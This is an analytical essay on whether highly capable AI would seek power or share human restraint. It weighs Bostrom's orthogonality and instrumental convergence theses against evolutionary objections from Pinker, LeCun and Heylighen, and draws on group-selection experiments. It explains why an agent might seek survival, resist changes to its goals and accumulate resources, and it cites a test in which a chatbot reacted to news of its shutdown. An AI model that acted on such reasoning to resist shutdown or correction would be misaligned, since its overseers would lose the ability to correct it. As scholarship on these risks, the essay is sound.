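# Anthropomorphic Optimism: Is It a Mistake to Expect AI to Share Human Restraint?

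## The dispute over whether a capable AI would want power

Anthropomorphism is the practice of predicting something non-human by imagining what a person would do in its place, when nothing about its causes justifies the comparison. In debates about artificial intelligence, the accusation of anthropomorphism is usually directed at the fear that an AI system much more capable than people would try to take power from them. Those who reject the fear say that it projects human ambition onto machines. Those who hold it reply that expecting a capable machine to be modest, cooperative or content projects human restraint onto it, and that restraint is a product of our species' history just as ambition is. Restraint here covers several traits, including kindness, that involve not taking what one could take. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) named this second error in *Anthropomorphic Optimism*. In this error,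 the predictor expects an outcome that they would also like.

In this dispute, an optimist expects a highly capable AI to be safe even without some special success in shaping its motives, and a pessimist does not. An optimist may still worry a good deal about job losses or AI weapons, and a pessimist may still think that such success is achievable.

The two camps also agree on more than the tone of the debate suggests. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down the arguments of guests on Lex Fridman's interview podcast into separate premises. Of 209 conclusions about existential risk from AI, 106 were pessimistic and 87 optimistic. The two sides disagreed about forecasts and about what causes what, but rarely about present facts. Where an AI's wish for power would come from is a question about causes.

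### Why a capable AI might seek power

The careful version of the pessimists' argument relies on a distinction between two kinds of goal, and does not assume that an AI would be ambitious. An agent wants a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal only as a means. If a household robot's final goal is to bring its owner coffee, then opening the kitchen door is an instrumental goal, and so, less obviously, is staying switched on. The computer scientist Stuart Russell puts this as "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead," a line that the philosopher Maarten Boudry, who disagrees with the pessimists, repeats in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026).

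Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, based the argument on two theses. One of these, the orthogonality thesis, holds that more or less any level of intelligence could be combined with any final goal. In Bostrom's example, an AI could be extremely intelligent even if its only final goal were to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines. Bostrom, a philosopher, uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and reasoning from ends to means, which leaves open whether a fully *rational* being would have better aims. The thesis concerns what is possible, and Bostrom adds that it does not imply that giving a machine a chosen goal is easy in practice. He also allows for unusual exceptions, such as a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid, which might not stay intelligent for long.

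The orthogonality thesis alone does not imply that an AI would or would not want power. Bostrom considers three ways to predict what a very intelligent machine would do. If its designers are competent enough to give it the goal they intended, we can base predictions on that goal. If it is a digital copy of a human brain and keeps human motives, we can base them on those motives. The third way is to look for reasons that would apply to the machine whatever its goal. This leads to the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that certain instrumental goals would help with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

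Survival is the simplest case. If an agent's goal extends into the future, continuing to exist lets the agent keep working towards it, so the agent has a reason to survive even if it places no value on its own existence. It has a similar reason to stop anyone from changing its final goals, since a later version of itself with different goals would no longer work towards the present ones. More intelligent agents are more likely to notice these reasons. In a comment under his 2008 essay, Yudkowsky illustrates the thesis with two agents, one that cares only about making paperclips and one that cares only about making cheesecakes. Both want to survive and to capture all the resources in the universe, and each would prefer the other dead. Neither has any use for humans, who would want some of the same resources.

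The argument that a capable AI would seek power does not assume that it would enjoy power. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro had earlier written of "basic drives" in AI systems, but Bostrom objected to the word because it suggests an inner urge that people feel and sometimes resist. He points out that most people file a tax return to avoid trouble that would interfere with their other goals, and we would not normally say they have a drive to file it.

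Pessimists do not always speak so carefully. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, concluded that "They want to survive like we do" from a test in which researchers sent a chatbot an email announcing its shutdown. When a reporter for Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) asked him whether the chatbot had a survival instinct, he returned to the argument about means and ends, saying that a sufficiently intelligent agent that can create subgoals will realise what it needs.

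### Why critics put the wish for power down to evolution

In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker (2015) argues that stories of AI takeover “project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence.” He wrote the essay for the website Edge, which had asked its contributors what they thought about machines that think (Bensinger, 2015). Pinker reasons that intelligence is the ability to find new means to a goal, and that the goal itself comes from somewhere else, so being smart is different from wanting something. He attributes the despots and killers of human history to natural selection, which shaped “testosterone-sensitive circuits in a certain species of primate.” A machine does not have that ancestry, and Pinker sees no reason why it would come to want what the primates wanted.

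He also addresses the worry that a system might pursue one goal (his example is commandeering energy) so cleverly that it undermines another, such as human safety. He expected AI to progress slowly enough for engineers to add safeguards as they went along, and thought it bizarre to suppose that they would not. This answer does not rely on an argument about evolution.

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, and Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, made the evolutionary case at more length in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American in September 2019. They argue that people fear AI because they confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. They consider this understandable, since intelligence was key to social dominance among our primate ancestors, and dominance brought reproductive success. But they see intelligence as an adaptation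 like claws or flight, which does not generate a drive for domination "any more than horns do." In their account, natural selection hardwired a survival instinct into organisms. AI systems never went through natural selection and so never had to evolve that instinct, which means their intelligence can serve "whatever goals we set for it."

Bostrom could accept much of this. His paper opens with a warning against anthropomorphism, and Pinker's remark that goals are extraneous to intelligence comes close to the orthogonality thesis. Pinker, LeCun and Zador conclude from the separation of intelligence and goals that a machine won't want power unless somebody makes it want power, but Bostrom concludes that its final goals could be almost anything, and that some reasons for gaining power would arise under most of them.

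People now argue mostly about large language models, which produce text and acquire their abilities in a way neither Pinker nor LeCun and Zador described. Training these models has two main stages. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the missing or following words in a vast quantity of mostly human writing. Given a recipe that breaks off at "preheat the oven to", it guesses what comes next, and the training procedure strengthens the internal connections behind a good guess and weakens those behind a bad one. Reinforcement learning then rewards some behaviours over others. If human raters prefer a courteous draft of a letter to a curt one, the procedure makes courteous drafts more likely.

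Francis Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, applies the evolutionary answer to language models. He starts further back than Pinker does, with what it takes to be alive. A living thing has to keep rebuilding itself out of food and energy, or it dies. Natural selection removed the organisms that were bad at this, and the survivors have an inner drive towards whatever keeps them going. A thirsty animal will travel far to find water, whereas a river in a drought does nothing to refill itself. On Heylighen's account, a language model resembles the river. If the electricity failed, it would stop and do nothing to restore the current. Its goals come from its users. Heylighen allows that a model can form goals of its own along the way, but only ones subordinate to the user's.

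He grants that training is a kind of selection. Reinforcement learning strengthens successful responses and lets unsuccessful ones die out, much as evolution does with organisms, and the market selects among whole products in a similar way. But training selects for usefulness to the user, which he calls the opposite of being selfish, dominant or competitive. If anything, he thinks, it makes models submissive and inclined to flatter. He concludes that language models have no intrinsic motive to preserve themselves, dominate or compete for resources, and that nobody need worry about their wanting to enslave or exterminate humanity.

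Unlike the earlier critics, Heylighen denies that the orthogonality thesis applies to language models, because he holds that they absorb human values along with human knowledge. He also rejects instrumental convergence on computational grounds. He argues that an agent trying to remove every obstacle to its goal would first have to list them all, and that the list, which in his example includes termites, sunspots and nesting birds, is endless. He does see a risk if people build AI agents that can copy themselves and vary. Selection might then start to favour the agents that spread best, and those agents could come to compete with humans for electrical power.

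Boudry makes a similar argument about selection. In Quillette he calls natural selection a proven mechanism for producing selfish creatures, one that works on silicon as well as on carbon, but says that instrumental convergence rests on contested assumptions about how thinking and motivation connect. For both men, then, the reassurance holds only as long as humans, rather than blind competition, decide which systems continue.

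### Having no ambition, and having a good nature

Some critics who give the evolutionary answer claim only that an AI would lack a drive to dominate. Boudry makes this claim in his 2025 essay *The Selfish Machine*, where he says that two equally smart entities can have totally different aims or none, and "might just idly sit there, doing nothing." The academic paper behind the essay, also called *The Selfish Machine* and written by Boudry and the philosopher Simon Friederich, describes the optimists' position in similarly limited terms. On that view, there is no reason to suppose that digital systems will develop human-like drives for dominance, because they are not the product of natural selection. Someone who holds only this view has ruled out one trait but has not predicted what an AI will be like.

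Some writers also expect AI to be cooperative or obedient. Boudry (2026), in *Why HAL 9000 Feared Death (and Real AIs Don’t)*, compares the development of AI to the domestication of animals, with human designers choosing which systems get to “reproduce” and selecting for cooperativeness, friendliness and obedience. LeCun and Zador speculate that if humans had evolved from elephants or orangutans, they might associate intelligence less with dominance and see it more as an aid to cooperation. They conclude that even in the worst case the robots “will remain under our command.” Heylighen describes a submissive chatbot, which has a character of sorts, unlike the idle machine that Boudry also describes. Each of these writers gives some reason to expect friendliness, usually that people do the selecting or set the goals, but this is a further claim that does not follow from the absence of natural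 selection.

Pinker's most cited remark in this dispute falls somewhere between the two. Right after the passage on despots, he finds it telling that many “techno-prophets” never consider the possibility that AI will “naturally develop along female lines”, able to solve problems but with no desire to kill innocents or dominate civilisation. His wording points to a possibility that others overlook, rather than forecasting it, and mocks the male imagination behind the stories. Michael Shermer's *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet* (2017) makes the claim stronger, with Pinker suggesting that the female version was “equally possible”, a phrase that is not in the original.

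Even on the mildest reading, Pinker's remark replaces one human type with another. The alpha male and the capable woman with no desire for conquest both come from the social life of one primate species. Any differences between the sexes in this respect come from the same natural selection that he had just used to explain the despots. His main argument, that goals are separate from intelligence, gives no more reason to expect a feminine machine than a masculine one.

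### The counter-charge

The pessimists' reply predates most of the remarks it is now used to answer. Yudkowsky posted "Anthropomorphic Optimism" in August 2008, more than six years before Pinker's contribution to Edge. The essay describes the core fallacy of anthropomorphism as expecting “the black box of your brain” to predict something whose causes are quite unlike a brain's. Most of it concerns biology, and its central case is a group of biologists who expected predators to restrain their own breeding for the common good. AI comes up only in passing, in the line “An AI will not necessarily work like you do” and in an admission that the essay has “a fairly heavy subtext” about unfriendly AI. Yudkowsky was blunter in the comments, where he told one reader that designers' vague arguments about how friendly they expected their AI to be could be thrown out.

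In 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, with an online supplement that also applies the rule against anthropomorphism to arguments on their own side. In the supplement's *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, they reject the claim that overworked, unpaid AIs will grow resentful and turn on humanity. They share its gloomy conclusion, but argue that a machine can be highly intelligent without the neural circuitry that underlies vengefulness or a sense of fairness in people. They expect AI to be indifferent to humans and to kill them as a side effect of pursuing something else, or as a stepping stone to it. Heylighen cites the same book for a different motive, the fear that AI will want, as humans do, to establish control and eliminate rivals.

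The reply appears in a broader form in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, an online article about why arguments for pessimism seem strange to so many people. (Alignment is the work of giving AI systems the aims their makers intend.) The article lists several human intuitions, including the belief that “kindness, deference, and corrigibility are natural”, where corrigibility means readiness to accept correction. Another is that treating people as a resource to exploit, like a car engine, is a weird anomaly rather than the obvious default. The article discusses these intuitions in terms of the brain's innate reward system, which also makes pain bad and eating when hungry good.

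## What anthropomorphic optimism is and how the error happens

Yudkowsky's explanation of the error starts with how people make ordinary plans. A person with a problem to solve thinks of a few sensible options and picks one, because there are far too many possible actions to score them all. Yudkowsky describes the brain as a search process that produces options ranking high in its owner's preferences. This is efficient because the brain never spends time on the rest.

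His example is a tribe that knows food will soon run short. One member might propose that each couple have a single child and then use birth control until the shortage has passed. Nobody has to work out that hopping about on one leg or chewing off their own toes would be useless, because those ideas never come up. Nobody proposes having as many children as possible and then hunting and eating one another's children, "especially the girls", either. Unlike hopping, this plan would leave the tribe with fewer people to feed, but it doesn't come up because the people looking for a solution would find it so repellent.

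How high an option ranks depends on who or what does the ranking. Natural selection has no preferences in the ordinary sense, but it does sort genes, since variants that leave more copies replace variants that leave fewer. A gene that makes an animal breed less for the good of its group leaves fewer copies than one that makes it breed freely and eat its neighbours' young. Yudkowsky thinks the two are about equally simple as mutations, so there is no reason to expect the gentler one to appear first, and the other would rapidly replace it in a population.

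Suppose a biologist wants to predict what will happen to predators whose prey is running out. The biologist wonders what would solve the problem and thinks of the same answers as the hungry tribe, with limited breeding near the top of the list and cannibalism missing. Skipping repellent options saves people time when they plan for themselves, but it can mislead them when they predict what something else will do, because the skipped option may be the one that happens.

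If the biologist said aloud, "I would have the predators hold back, so evolution will too", colleagues would spot the bad step immediately. Yudkowsky says he occasionally meets the error in this bare form in his work on AI, but more often people defend it with an argument. People who hear that an AI need not work as they do rarely drop their conclusion. They come up with a reason why any AI has to reason the way they do, and they usually believe it. Yudkowsky compares this to erasing everything above the bottom line of an argument and filling in new reasons for the same conclusion.

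He also offers an evolutionary explanation for this. Our ancestors lived in political groups, and people who could argue that executing a rival was necessary for the tribe's good, and not only their own, left more descendants. Since people argue better for what they honestly believe, he thinks we evolved to believe that other people's goals really favour our plans. This is the least secure part of the account. In the comments under the essay, Michael Vassar objected that research on deception had fairly soundly refuted the idea that honest believers persuade better, because most people detect lies at about the rate of chance. The rest of the account doesn't depend on this idea, since people may defend conclusions they reached in other ways whether or not they evolved to do so.

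The account includes two failures that can occur separately. The biologist may never think of the unpleasant possibility, or may like the picture of a balanced nature and look for ways to keep it. Someone who simply hadn't thought of cannibalism should accept the possibility quickly once somebody mentions it, while someone attached to the pleasant answer will come back with another argument for it. The distinction matters in practice because listing more possibilities corrects the first failure but does little for the second.

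### Whose preferences the predictor consults

In the 2008 comments, a reader who signed as J Thomas raised the good objection that humans facing a shortage of resources *did* find the nastier solution. According to Thomas, people traditionally enslaved their neighbours, made them produce food for the masters' children, and prevented them from raising children of their own. China tried limiting everybody's children, but Thomas explained that it officially had no outsiders to enslave and so had to look fair. He concluded that Yudkowsky, being a good man, had "applied anthropomorphic optimism to human beings."

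Yudkowsky replied that he had claimed the idea of eating the girls would not occur to the reader and had not occurred to the biologists, not that no human would think of it. He wrote that anthropomorphism can just as easily be "1st-World-o-morphism and usually is."

The reply is a fair defence of the mechanism, but it changes what the mechanism is about. The few options that come to a person's mind depend on who they are and how they were raised, and "what a human would do" covers a much wider range. So a person who pictures an AI living modestly among its neighbours may be picturing how decent people in a prosperous country behave, rather than how humans in general do.

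### The biologists who expected predators to hold back

Yudkowsky took his central example from a real dispute, which he had described earlier in *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism* (2007). Before 1966, Vero Wynne-Edwards, Warder Allee, J. L. Brereton and other biologists believed that predators would voluntarily limit their breeding to avoid exhausting their prey. They attributed this restraint to group selection. If a species lives in mostly separate groups, a group that breeds without limit may eat all its prey and die out, while a group that holds back will survive and send colonists into the empty territory.

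Yudkowsky uses foxes and rabbits in place of the species actually in dispute, which he says he has forgotten. Restraint also benefits foxes that don't practise it. When some foxes have fewer cubs, the uneaten rabbits go to any fox that can catch them, including the many cubs of the foxes that did not hold back. A gene for restraint can survive only if its benefits go mainly to other carriers of the gene. Yudkowsky gives the condition as C/B < F<sub>ST</sub>, where C is what an animal loses by holding back, B is what the others gain, and F<sub>ST</sub> is the average relatedness between an animal and a randomly chosen neighbour that benefits. If a fox loses the equivalent of one cub by holding back and its neighbours gain the equivalent of five, C/B is 0.2, so the neighbours would have to be almost as closely related as half-siblings (0.25).

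He also describes a simulation in which altruism survives only under narrow conditions. Altruism reduces an animal's fitness by 3%, an entirely altruistic group is twice as fit as an entirely selfish one, each group has 25 members, and newcomers from other groups replace 20% of the animals that die. Under those settings, altruists and selfish animals persist side by side. If the group size rises to 50, or the reduction in fitness rises to 6%, only selfish animals remain. If the benefit of altruism falls by half, selfish animals take over completely or nearly so.

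Animals may still have fewer young than they can. A bird might lay four large eggs instead of eight small ones because more chicks survive that way. If half the chicks from the large eggs live, but only a fifth of those from the small eggs do, the bird raises 2 chicks on average instead of 1.6. Laying fewer eggs benefits the bird itself, so it is not a sacrifice for the group. A reader of the 2007 essay thought Yudkowsky was too harsh on the early biologists, who could have started from the observation that elephants, lions and humans have few young at a time. Yudkowsky replied that the biologist George Williams had addressed this by showing that observed cases of apparent restraint closely match what is best for the individual.

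The reader's point does bear on Yudkowsky's account of the biologists, though. He claims that they began with a beautiful picture of nature in harmony and then looked for a mechanism, but he cites no letters or drafts to show it. He infers this from how attractive their answer was, and they might instead have begun with the elephants.

The biological conclusion is clearer than the psychological one. Yudkowsky says observation counted for more than the mathematics, because predators did not restrain their breeding and predator and prey populations crash all the time. According to *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups*, a paper on experiments with quail, the old form of group selection works best when groups are small and made up of close relatives, few individuals migrate between groups, and no members of failed groups survive. These conditions seem so rare that most biologists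 consider this form of selection an improbable explanation for cooperation, though some still argue about it.

### What Wade's beetles did

The biologist Michael Wade created in the laboratory the conditions for group selection that seemed unlikely in the wild. For *Group selections among laboratory populations of Tribolium* (1976), he kept many separate populations of the flour beetle *Tribolium castaneum*. Every 37 days he selected among whole populations by their number of adults, breeding the next set from the largest populations in one treatment and from the smallest in another. He used other populations to measure how selection among individuals affects population size without his intervention.

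According to *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor*, a later paper that describes the experiment, populations selected for large size averaged 178 beetles after nine rounds of 37 days, or about eleven months, while those selected for small size averaged 20. Selection between groups worked in this setting, partly because new populations came from a few old ones. In another set of populations, Wade left extinction to chance and found that extinction and recolonisation alone turned a large part of the variation in numbers into differences between populations, which group selection needs in order to work.

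According to Yudkowsky, the small populations stayed small because "the adults adapted to cannibalize eggs and larvae, especially female larvae." He considers it obvious that selecting for small populations would not produce individuals that restrained their own breeding. The hungry tribe would never consider the option the beetles arrived at.

Wade's own results are more complicated. Some of the populations selected for small size did have a higher rate of cannibalism than the controls, but others took longer to develop, and others laid fewer eggs on average. Wade explained that a population can stay small in many ways, so the same selection had different effects in different populations. A simpler version of the story still circulates. Binghamton University's *Beyond ‘survival’ of the fittest* (2026), a news article about a review that Wade helped to write, mentions only that beetles in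 the smaller groups evolved to eat eggs. It omits the detail about female larvae, which accounts for much of the horror in Yudkowsky's telling.

Biologists had known for decades before the experiment that flour beetles eat their own species' eggs. *Sublethal Exposure to Diatomaceous Earth Increases Net Fecundity of Flour Beetles* refers to many studies of the habit as a check on population growth. A specialist asked in 1975 how a flour beetle population might stay small would probably have put egg-eating high on the list. That fits the account of the error fairly well, since the specialist would be drawing on knowledge of beetles and not on what a person would do.

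The lower egg counts fit Yudkowsky's argument less well, because some beetle populations did end up breeding less. This was restraint only in a loose sense, since a person repeatedly selected the smallest populations, which nothing does in the wild, and a small, inbred population may have low fertility by chance, depending on which beetles founded it. Still, the claim that group selection would produce cannibals and not restrained breeders is too strong. Wade's result supports the more modest claim that the biologists had thought of only one of several possible outcomes, the most pleasant one.

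### When selecting groups produces peaceful animals

An experiment with hens suggests that an ugly outcome like the beetles' is not always the one to expect. David Sloan Wilson, a biologist who has defended group selection for decades, describes it in Prosocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection*. William Muir, an animal breeder at Purdue University, wanted hens that laid more eggs. In one line he bred from the best layer in each cage. In the other he bred from every hen in the cages that produced the most eggs.

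Breeding from the best individual hens made egg production *fall*. The best layer in a cage was often the one that bullied the others out of laying, and after six generations Muir had hens that attacked and killed one another. Breeding from the best cages gave him peaceful hens, and production rose by 160%. (Wilson says this took six generations, and Binghamton University says five.)

The hens and the beetles turned out differently because Muir and Wade selected for different things. In his small-population treatment, Wade selected for fewer adults, and eating eggs reduces the number of adults. In his second line, Muir selected cages that produced more eggs, and pecking a cage-mate to death reduces the number of eggs. Someone who knew the animals and the selection rule had a reasonable chance of predicting cannibalism in the beetles and docility in the hens. Someone who simply predicted the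 outcome they preferred would have been right about the hens but wrong about many of the beetles.

This bears on the comparison that optimists such as Boudry make between AI development and the domestication of animals. Whatever its merits, the comparison is a causal claim about who does the selecting and what they select for, so one has to answer it by examining what designers actually reward.

Biologists still disagree about how much group selection matters outside the laboratory. The review that Binghamton University describes found 280 studies of selection acting at several levels at once, in organisms from viruses to humans. According to Indiana University, the reviewers screened nearly 3,000 articles published from 1900 to 2024 and excluded theoretical models and opinion pieces. But *Experimental evolution in Heterandria formosa, a livebearing fish* reported no evolutionary response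 to a procedure much like Wade's, which selected for larger and smaller fish populations every six weeks. Pinker (2012), in *The False Allure of Group Selection*, called the idea's apparent reasonableness an illusion. Pessimists now answer Pinker's own essay on AI with the counter-charge, so rejecting the biologists' mistake evidently doesn't settle what a person will think about machines.

None of these findings supports the prediction that Yudkowsky criticised. Modern defenders of group selection work out when it should be strong enough to matter, and he acknowledges in the 2007 essay that the mathematics is wrong if it leaves out the structure of neighbourhoods. He also accepts that evolved ways of enforcing cooperation "change the game entirely".

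### Wishful thinking, vengeful robots and missing parts

Anthropomorphic optimism can be confused with plain wishful thinking, but it also involves attributing reasons to a process. A gambler who expects an ace because they need one is thinking wishfully, but does not imagine that the deck has a plan. The biologists in the predator case credited the process with its own reasons for arriving at their solution. Yudkowsky regards anthropomorphic optimism as one instance of a general problem. He describes optimism as ranking the possibilities by one's own preferences, picking one near the top, and somehow ending up with that as a prediction: "optimism in, optimism out."

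Anthropomorphic optimism is harder to notice than other kinds of optimism because natural selection does produce things that look like solutions, such as wings and eyes. People can then easily credit it with a solution they would have chosen themselves. Yudkowsky observes that physicists don't need training to stop them from treating electrons as people, because electrons do nothing that resembles thinking. Students of evolution, however, are warned against thinking of natural selection this way. By the same reasoning, people should be even more tempted to treat a system that holds a conversation as a person.

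Anthropomorphism does not have to be hopeful. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with old pulp magazine covers that show bug-eyed aliens carrying off beautiful women. They guess that the illustrators had no theory of how an insect-like species could come to find women attractive, but put themselves in the alien's place, found the woman attractive, and assumed the alien would too. An alien carrying off a pine tree would have seemed absurd to them, although nothing in the alien's history makes the tree a less likely choice. The story about resentful, overworked AIs, which Yudkowsky and Soares reject, also comes from imagining oneself in another's place.

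The opposite mistake is to treat an AI as a stereotypical machine, which Yudkowsky and Soares call mechanomorphism. In one version, an AI blindly carries on with its task until it wipes out humanity, never realising that nobody wanted this. Yudkowsky and Soares reject this story, although they expect the same outcome. They argue that an AI good at predicting the world would know what its operators meant, but worry that it would not care. The film *The Matrix* combines both mistakes, since its machines are unemotional but also feel disgust at human emotion.

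Yudkowsky and Soares's main example of mechanomorphism is Garry Kasparov. In 1989 an interviewer asked Kasparov, then the world chess champion, whether a computer would one day be champion, and he called the idea ridiculous: "Never shall I be beaten by a machine!" He said that intelligence included intuition and imagination, and asked whether anyone could picture a machine writing a novel. They guess that he expected a computer to make the logical moves a person would make but miss the creative ones.

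In February 1996 Kasparov played an early version of IBM's Deep Blue. In the first game the computer sacrificed a pawn, which stunned him because the move paid off only in the long term and he thought computers could not see that far. He called it "a wonderful and extremely human move." He still won the match, partly by giving the computer no concrete target to calculate towards, and concluded that he had a few years left. He lost the rematch in 1997.

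Deep Blue judged each position by a fairly crude rule, without anything like Kasparov's feel for the game, and made up for this by looking ahead through an enormous number of possible continuations. The search found good sacrifices because they tend to win, whether or not a human would call them creative. Yudkowsky and Soares compare Kasparov's expectation to thinking that a robot arm, which works differently from a human arm, must fail because it has no blood.

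The same reasoning applies to motivation. Deep Blue did not enjoy chess or wish to prove itself the best. A promising young player who suddenly lost those feelings would stop improving and probably stop playing, but Deep Blue kept searching for winning moves until the game ended. People without ambition tend to be placid because ambition supplies much of the human push to compete, and there is little to take its place. A machine without ambition may have some other mechanism that drives it to compete. Boudry's idle machine is possible, but the absence of human drives is not enough to establish it.

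An optimist can fairly point out that the Deep Blue example has limits. Deep Blue pursued only victory, because its engineers built it to look for winning moves. It never tried to get more computers or to prevent anyone from switching it off. The example therefore shows that relentless behaviour does not require a relentless temperament, but it gives no evidence that a machine will be relentless about anything its makers did not choose. Yudkowsky and Soares also admit in a footnote that Kasparov was partly right. The best chess programs today, such as Stockfish, combine search with a neural network that evaluates positions without looking ahead, and they play worse if either part is removed. Some of what humans use is useful to machines too, but one has to find out which parts.

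### What the diagnosis proves

A prediction reached this way can still be true. Yudkowsky himself writes in the 2007 essay that the world's stupidest person may say the Sun is shining without making it dark out. Biologists gave up on the idea of self-restraining predators because of calculations about fitness and relatedness and because real populations crashed. They did not need to explain why Wynne-Edwards found the idea attractive.

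The diagnosis can still lower one's confidence in an answer. Yudkowsky argues that when a question has many possible answers, nearly all of the work goes into picking out one as worth considering. If a person's taste picked the answer, and nothing connects that taste to the process in question, the answer has no more support than the alternatives nobody thought of. How improbable that makes it depends on how many alternatives there are and how one weighs them. One can at least start listing the alternatives for a question about predators, but for a question about minds in general, people dispute even how to weigh them.

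Wanting a particular answer does not always lead to error. A reader of the 2007 essay noted that mathematicians often feel sure of a result and then work backwards to a proof. This does no harm, because other people can check each step of the proof regardless of how the mathematician came to believe the result. When a reader of the 2008 essay asked how anyone could overcome the problem if everyone has preferences, Yudkowsky answered, "And yet somehow, bridges stay up." Engineers badly want their bridges to stand, but their predictions are good because they calculate loads. Someone who expects a benign AI and can give a similarly checkable reason has therefore answered the charge of anthropomorphic optimism, even if they also want that conclusion to be true.

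Yudkowsky's account also gives critics a way to dismiss such reasons without checking them. If people habitually invent new arguments for conclusions they already hold, any new argument from an optimist can look like another rationalization. Optimists would have no way to answer the charge if critics used it that way. A reader of the 2008 essay made a related complaint, that Yudkowsky seemed to be predicting the downfall of the biologists' theories after the fact. The essay also doesn't show how often attractive predictions go wrong, because it relies on a single theory chosen for its failure and doesn't count the attractive predictions that came true.

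Inferring "it will" from "I would" is also a mistake when the predictor dreads the conclusion. A person who expects an AI to seize power because they can imagine wanting to in its position is reasoning the same way as the biologists who expected foxes to show restraint. The argument from instrumental convergence avoids this inference. But the pessimists who use it still have to work out what a paperclip-making machine would do, and they have only human brains to do it with. The plans they think of will be ones a human strategist would think of, and conquest is a very familiar human plan. Whether it would also rank high for almost any capable agent needs a separate argument, and the pessimists' alarm is not evidence that it would.

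## The space of possible minds and what can be inferred from it

Forecasters who distrust their own tastes can start from the full range of minds that could exist and ask what its size implies. This range is usually called the space of possible minds, after "The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds", a 1984 paper by the philosopher and computer scientist Aaron Sloman. Sloman wanted one account that would cover people, animals and machines as "behaving systems". Mind Matters (2022), a news site, quotes his conclusion that "we must abandon the idea that there is one major boundary" between things with minds and things without. He thought there were many discontinuities instead.

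Later writers kept the phrase and broadened its meaning. In *The Space of Possible Minds*, Shanahan (2018) includes extraterrestrials, creatures that could have evolved but never did, and every AI that people might build. In *The Universe of Minds*, Yampolskiy (2014) equates minds with software and argues that there are infinitely many of them.

Yudkowsky's "The Design Space of Minds-in-General", published in June 2008, two months before "Anthropomorphic Optimism", maps the space of possible minds, with all of humanity as a tiny dot. Around the dot is a region of enhanced humans, then a region of whatever they might grow into, then everything else. The term "AI" covers nearly all of the map, and Yudkowsky compares it to a word for everything that isn't a duck. He therefore thinks that asking what AIs will want is a trick question.

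Bostrom gives the same warning by comparing Hannah Arendt, the political philosopher, with Benny Hill, the television comedian. He argues that the two are close together among all logically possible minds. They seem to have had very little in common because people judge such differences on a scale calibrated to other humans. If their brains lay side by side, an observer might not be able to tell which was whose.

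He thinks an AI could be stranger than an alien. Because an alien would have evolved, it might well care about food, temperature, injury or its offspring, and a social alien might feel loyalty to its group and resent free-riders. An artificial mind need not care about any of these things. These motives can lead to cooperation as well as competition, so his argument removes one reason to expect a machine to be decent and one reason to expect it to be belligerent.

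How far apart two minds are depends on what one compares, though. Arendt and Hill are close in anatomy but would say very different things in conversation. Two systems built very differently might also behave alike. Bostrom acknowledges in a footnote that differences that look small in a brain can have large effects on how it works.

### A claim about all minds

Yudkowsky argues against generalising about minds by counting how many are possible. A bit is either 0 or 1, so each extra bit doubles the number of things that can be described. A trillion bits can therefore describe up to 2<sup>1,000,000,000,000</sup> different minds, a number with about 300 billion digits. A single exception disproves the claim that all of these minds have some property, so each mind is a chance for the claim to be false. Each mind is also a chance for the claim that at least one of them has the property to be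 true. Yudkowsky concludes that people should resist saying that all minds do something, or that none do.

A single counterexample would refute the claim that all capable minds are modest, or the claim that all capable minds are ambitious. Most people could name capable humans who are grasping and others who are content. For machines far more capable than people, the refutation relies on the orthogonality thesis, under which a superintelligent system could have the final goal of collecting as much as it can or of leaving everything as it found it.

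In a 2016 exchange about the thesis, Yudkowsky described the kind of guess he wanted the argument to correct. People ask what AIs will want, feel that paperclips can't be right, and conclude, "I bet they want mostly to be left alone." The argument counts against this prediction of restraint, but it counts equally against the pessimistic claim that every intelligent being must want to dominate. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis avoids this objection because it concerns many agents, not all, so an agent whose final goal was to disturb nothing could be an exception.

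However, the number of possible minds does not determine how probable any particular kind of mind is. Anton Geraschenko, who began that exchange by doubting the orthogonality thesis, compares the argument from the number of possible minds to claiming that some whole number must have two different prime factorisations "because there are so many integers" (*I'm skeptical of Orthogonal*, 2016). No whole number does, even though there are infinitely many, because a theorem rules it out for all of them. Geraschenko thinks that similar theorems might show that great cognitive power restricts an agent's goals.

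Geraschenko tested the argument on circular preferences, such as those of an agent that prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea. If the size of the space of possible minds were enough to establish the orthogonality thesis, there should be arbitrarily powerful agents with such preferences, but the supporters of the thesis he had asked said there were none. Yudkowsky accepted the point, replying that the argument from size "doesn't finish the story" and would prove far too much if it did. He still valued it as a corrective to bad intuitions, but rested the thesis on other arguments, including that an agent would not choose to change its own final goals.

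The size of the space of possible minds is enough to reject a universal claim about them if its only support is that exceptions are hard to imagine, but not if the claim has been proved. *Orthogonality Thesis*, a LessWrong reference page that dates part of its discussion to early 2017, reports no known case of anyone familiar with the advanced arguments who still thinks capable AI systems adopt human-friendly goals automatically.

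### Possible, rare and unlikely to be built

People who argue from the space of possible minds sometimes conflate three claims: that restrained minds are possible, that they are rare among possible minds, and that the minds people actually build will probably not be restrained. The third is the one that matters for forecasting.

Almost nobody disputes that restrained minds are possible. The orthogonality thesis is only about what can exist, as Armstrong's *General purpose intelligence* makes explicit. The LessWrong page adds that we can't infer from the thesis whether a researcher would want to build a paperclip-maker or a nice AI. *A Tale of 2.5 Orthogonality Theses* notes that even if no law connects intelligence to motives, superintelligent systems might turn out to have strongly correlated motives, as humans do.

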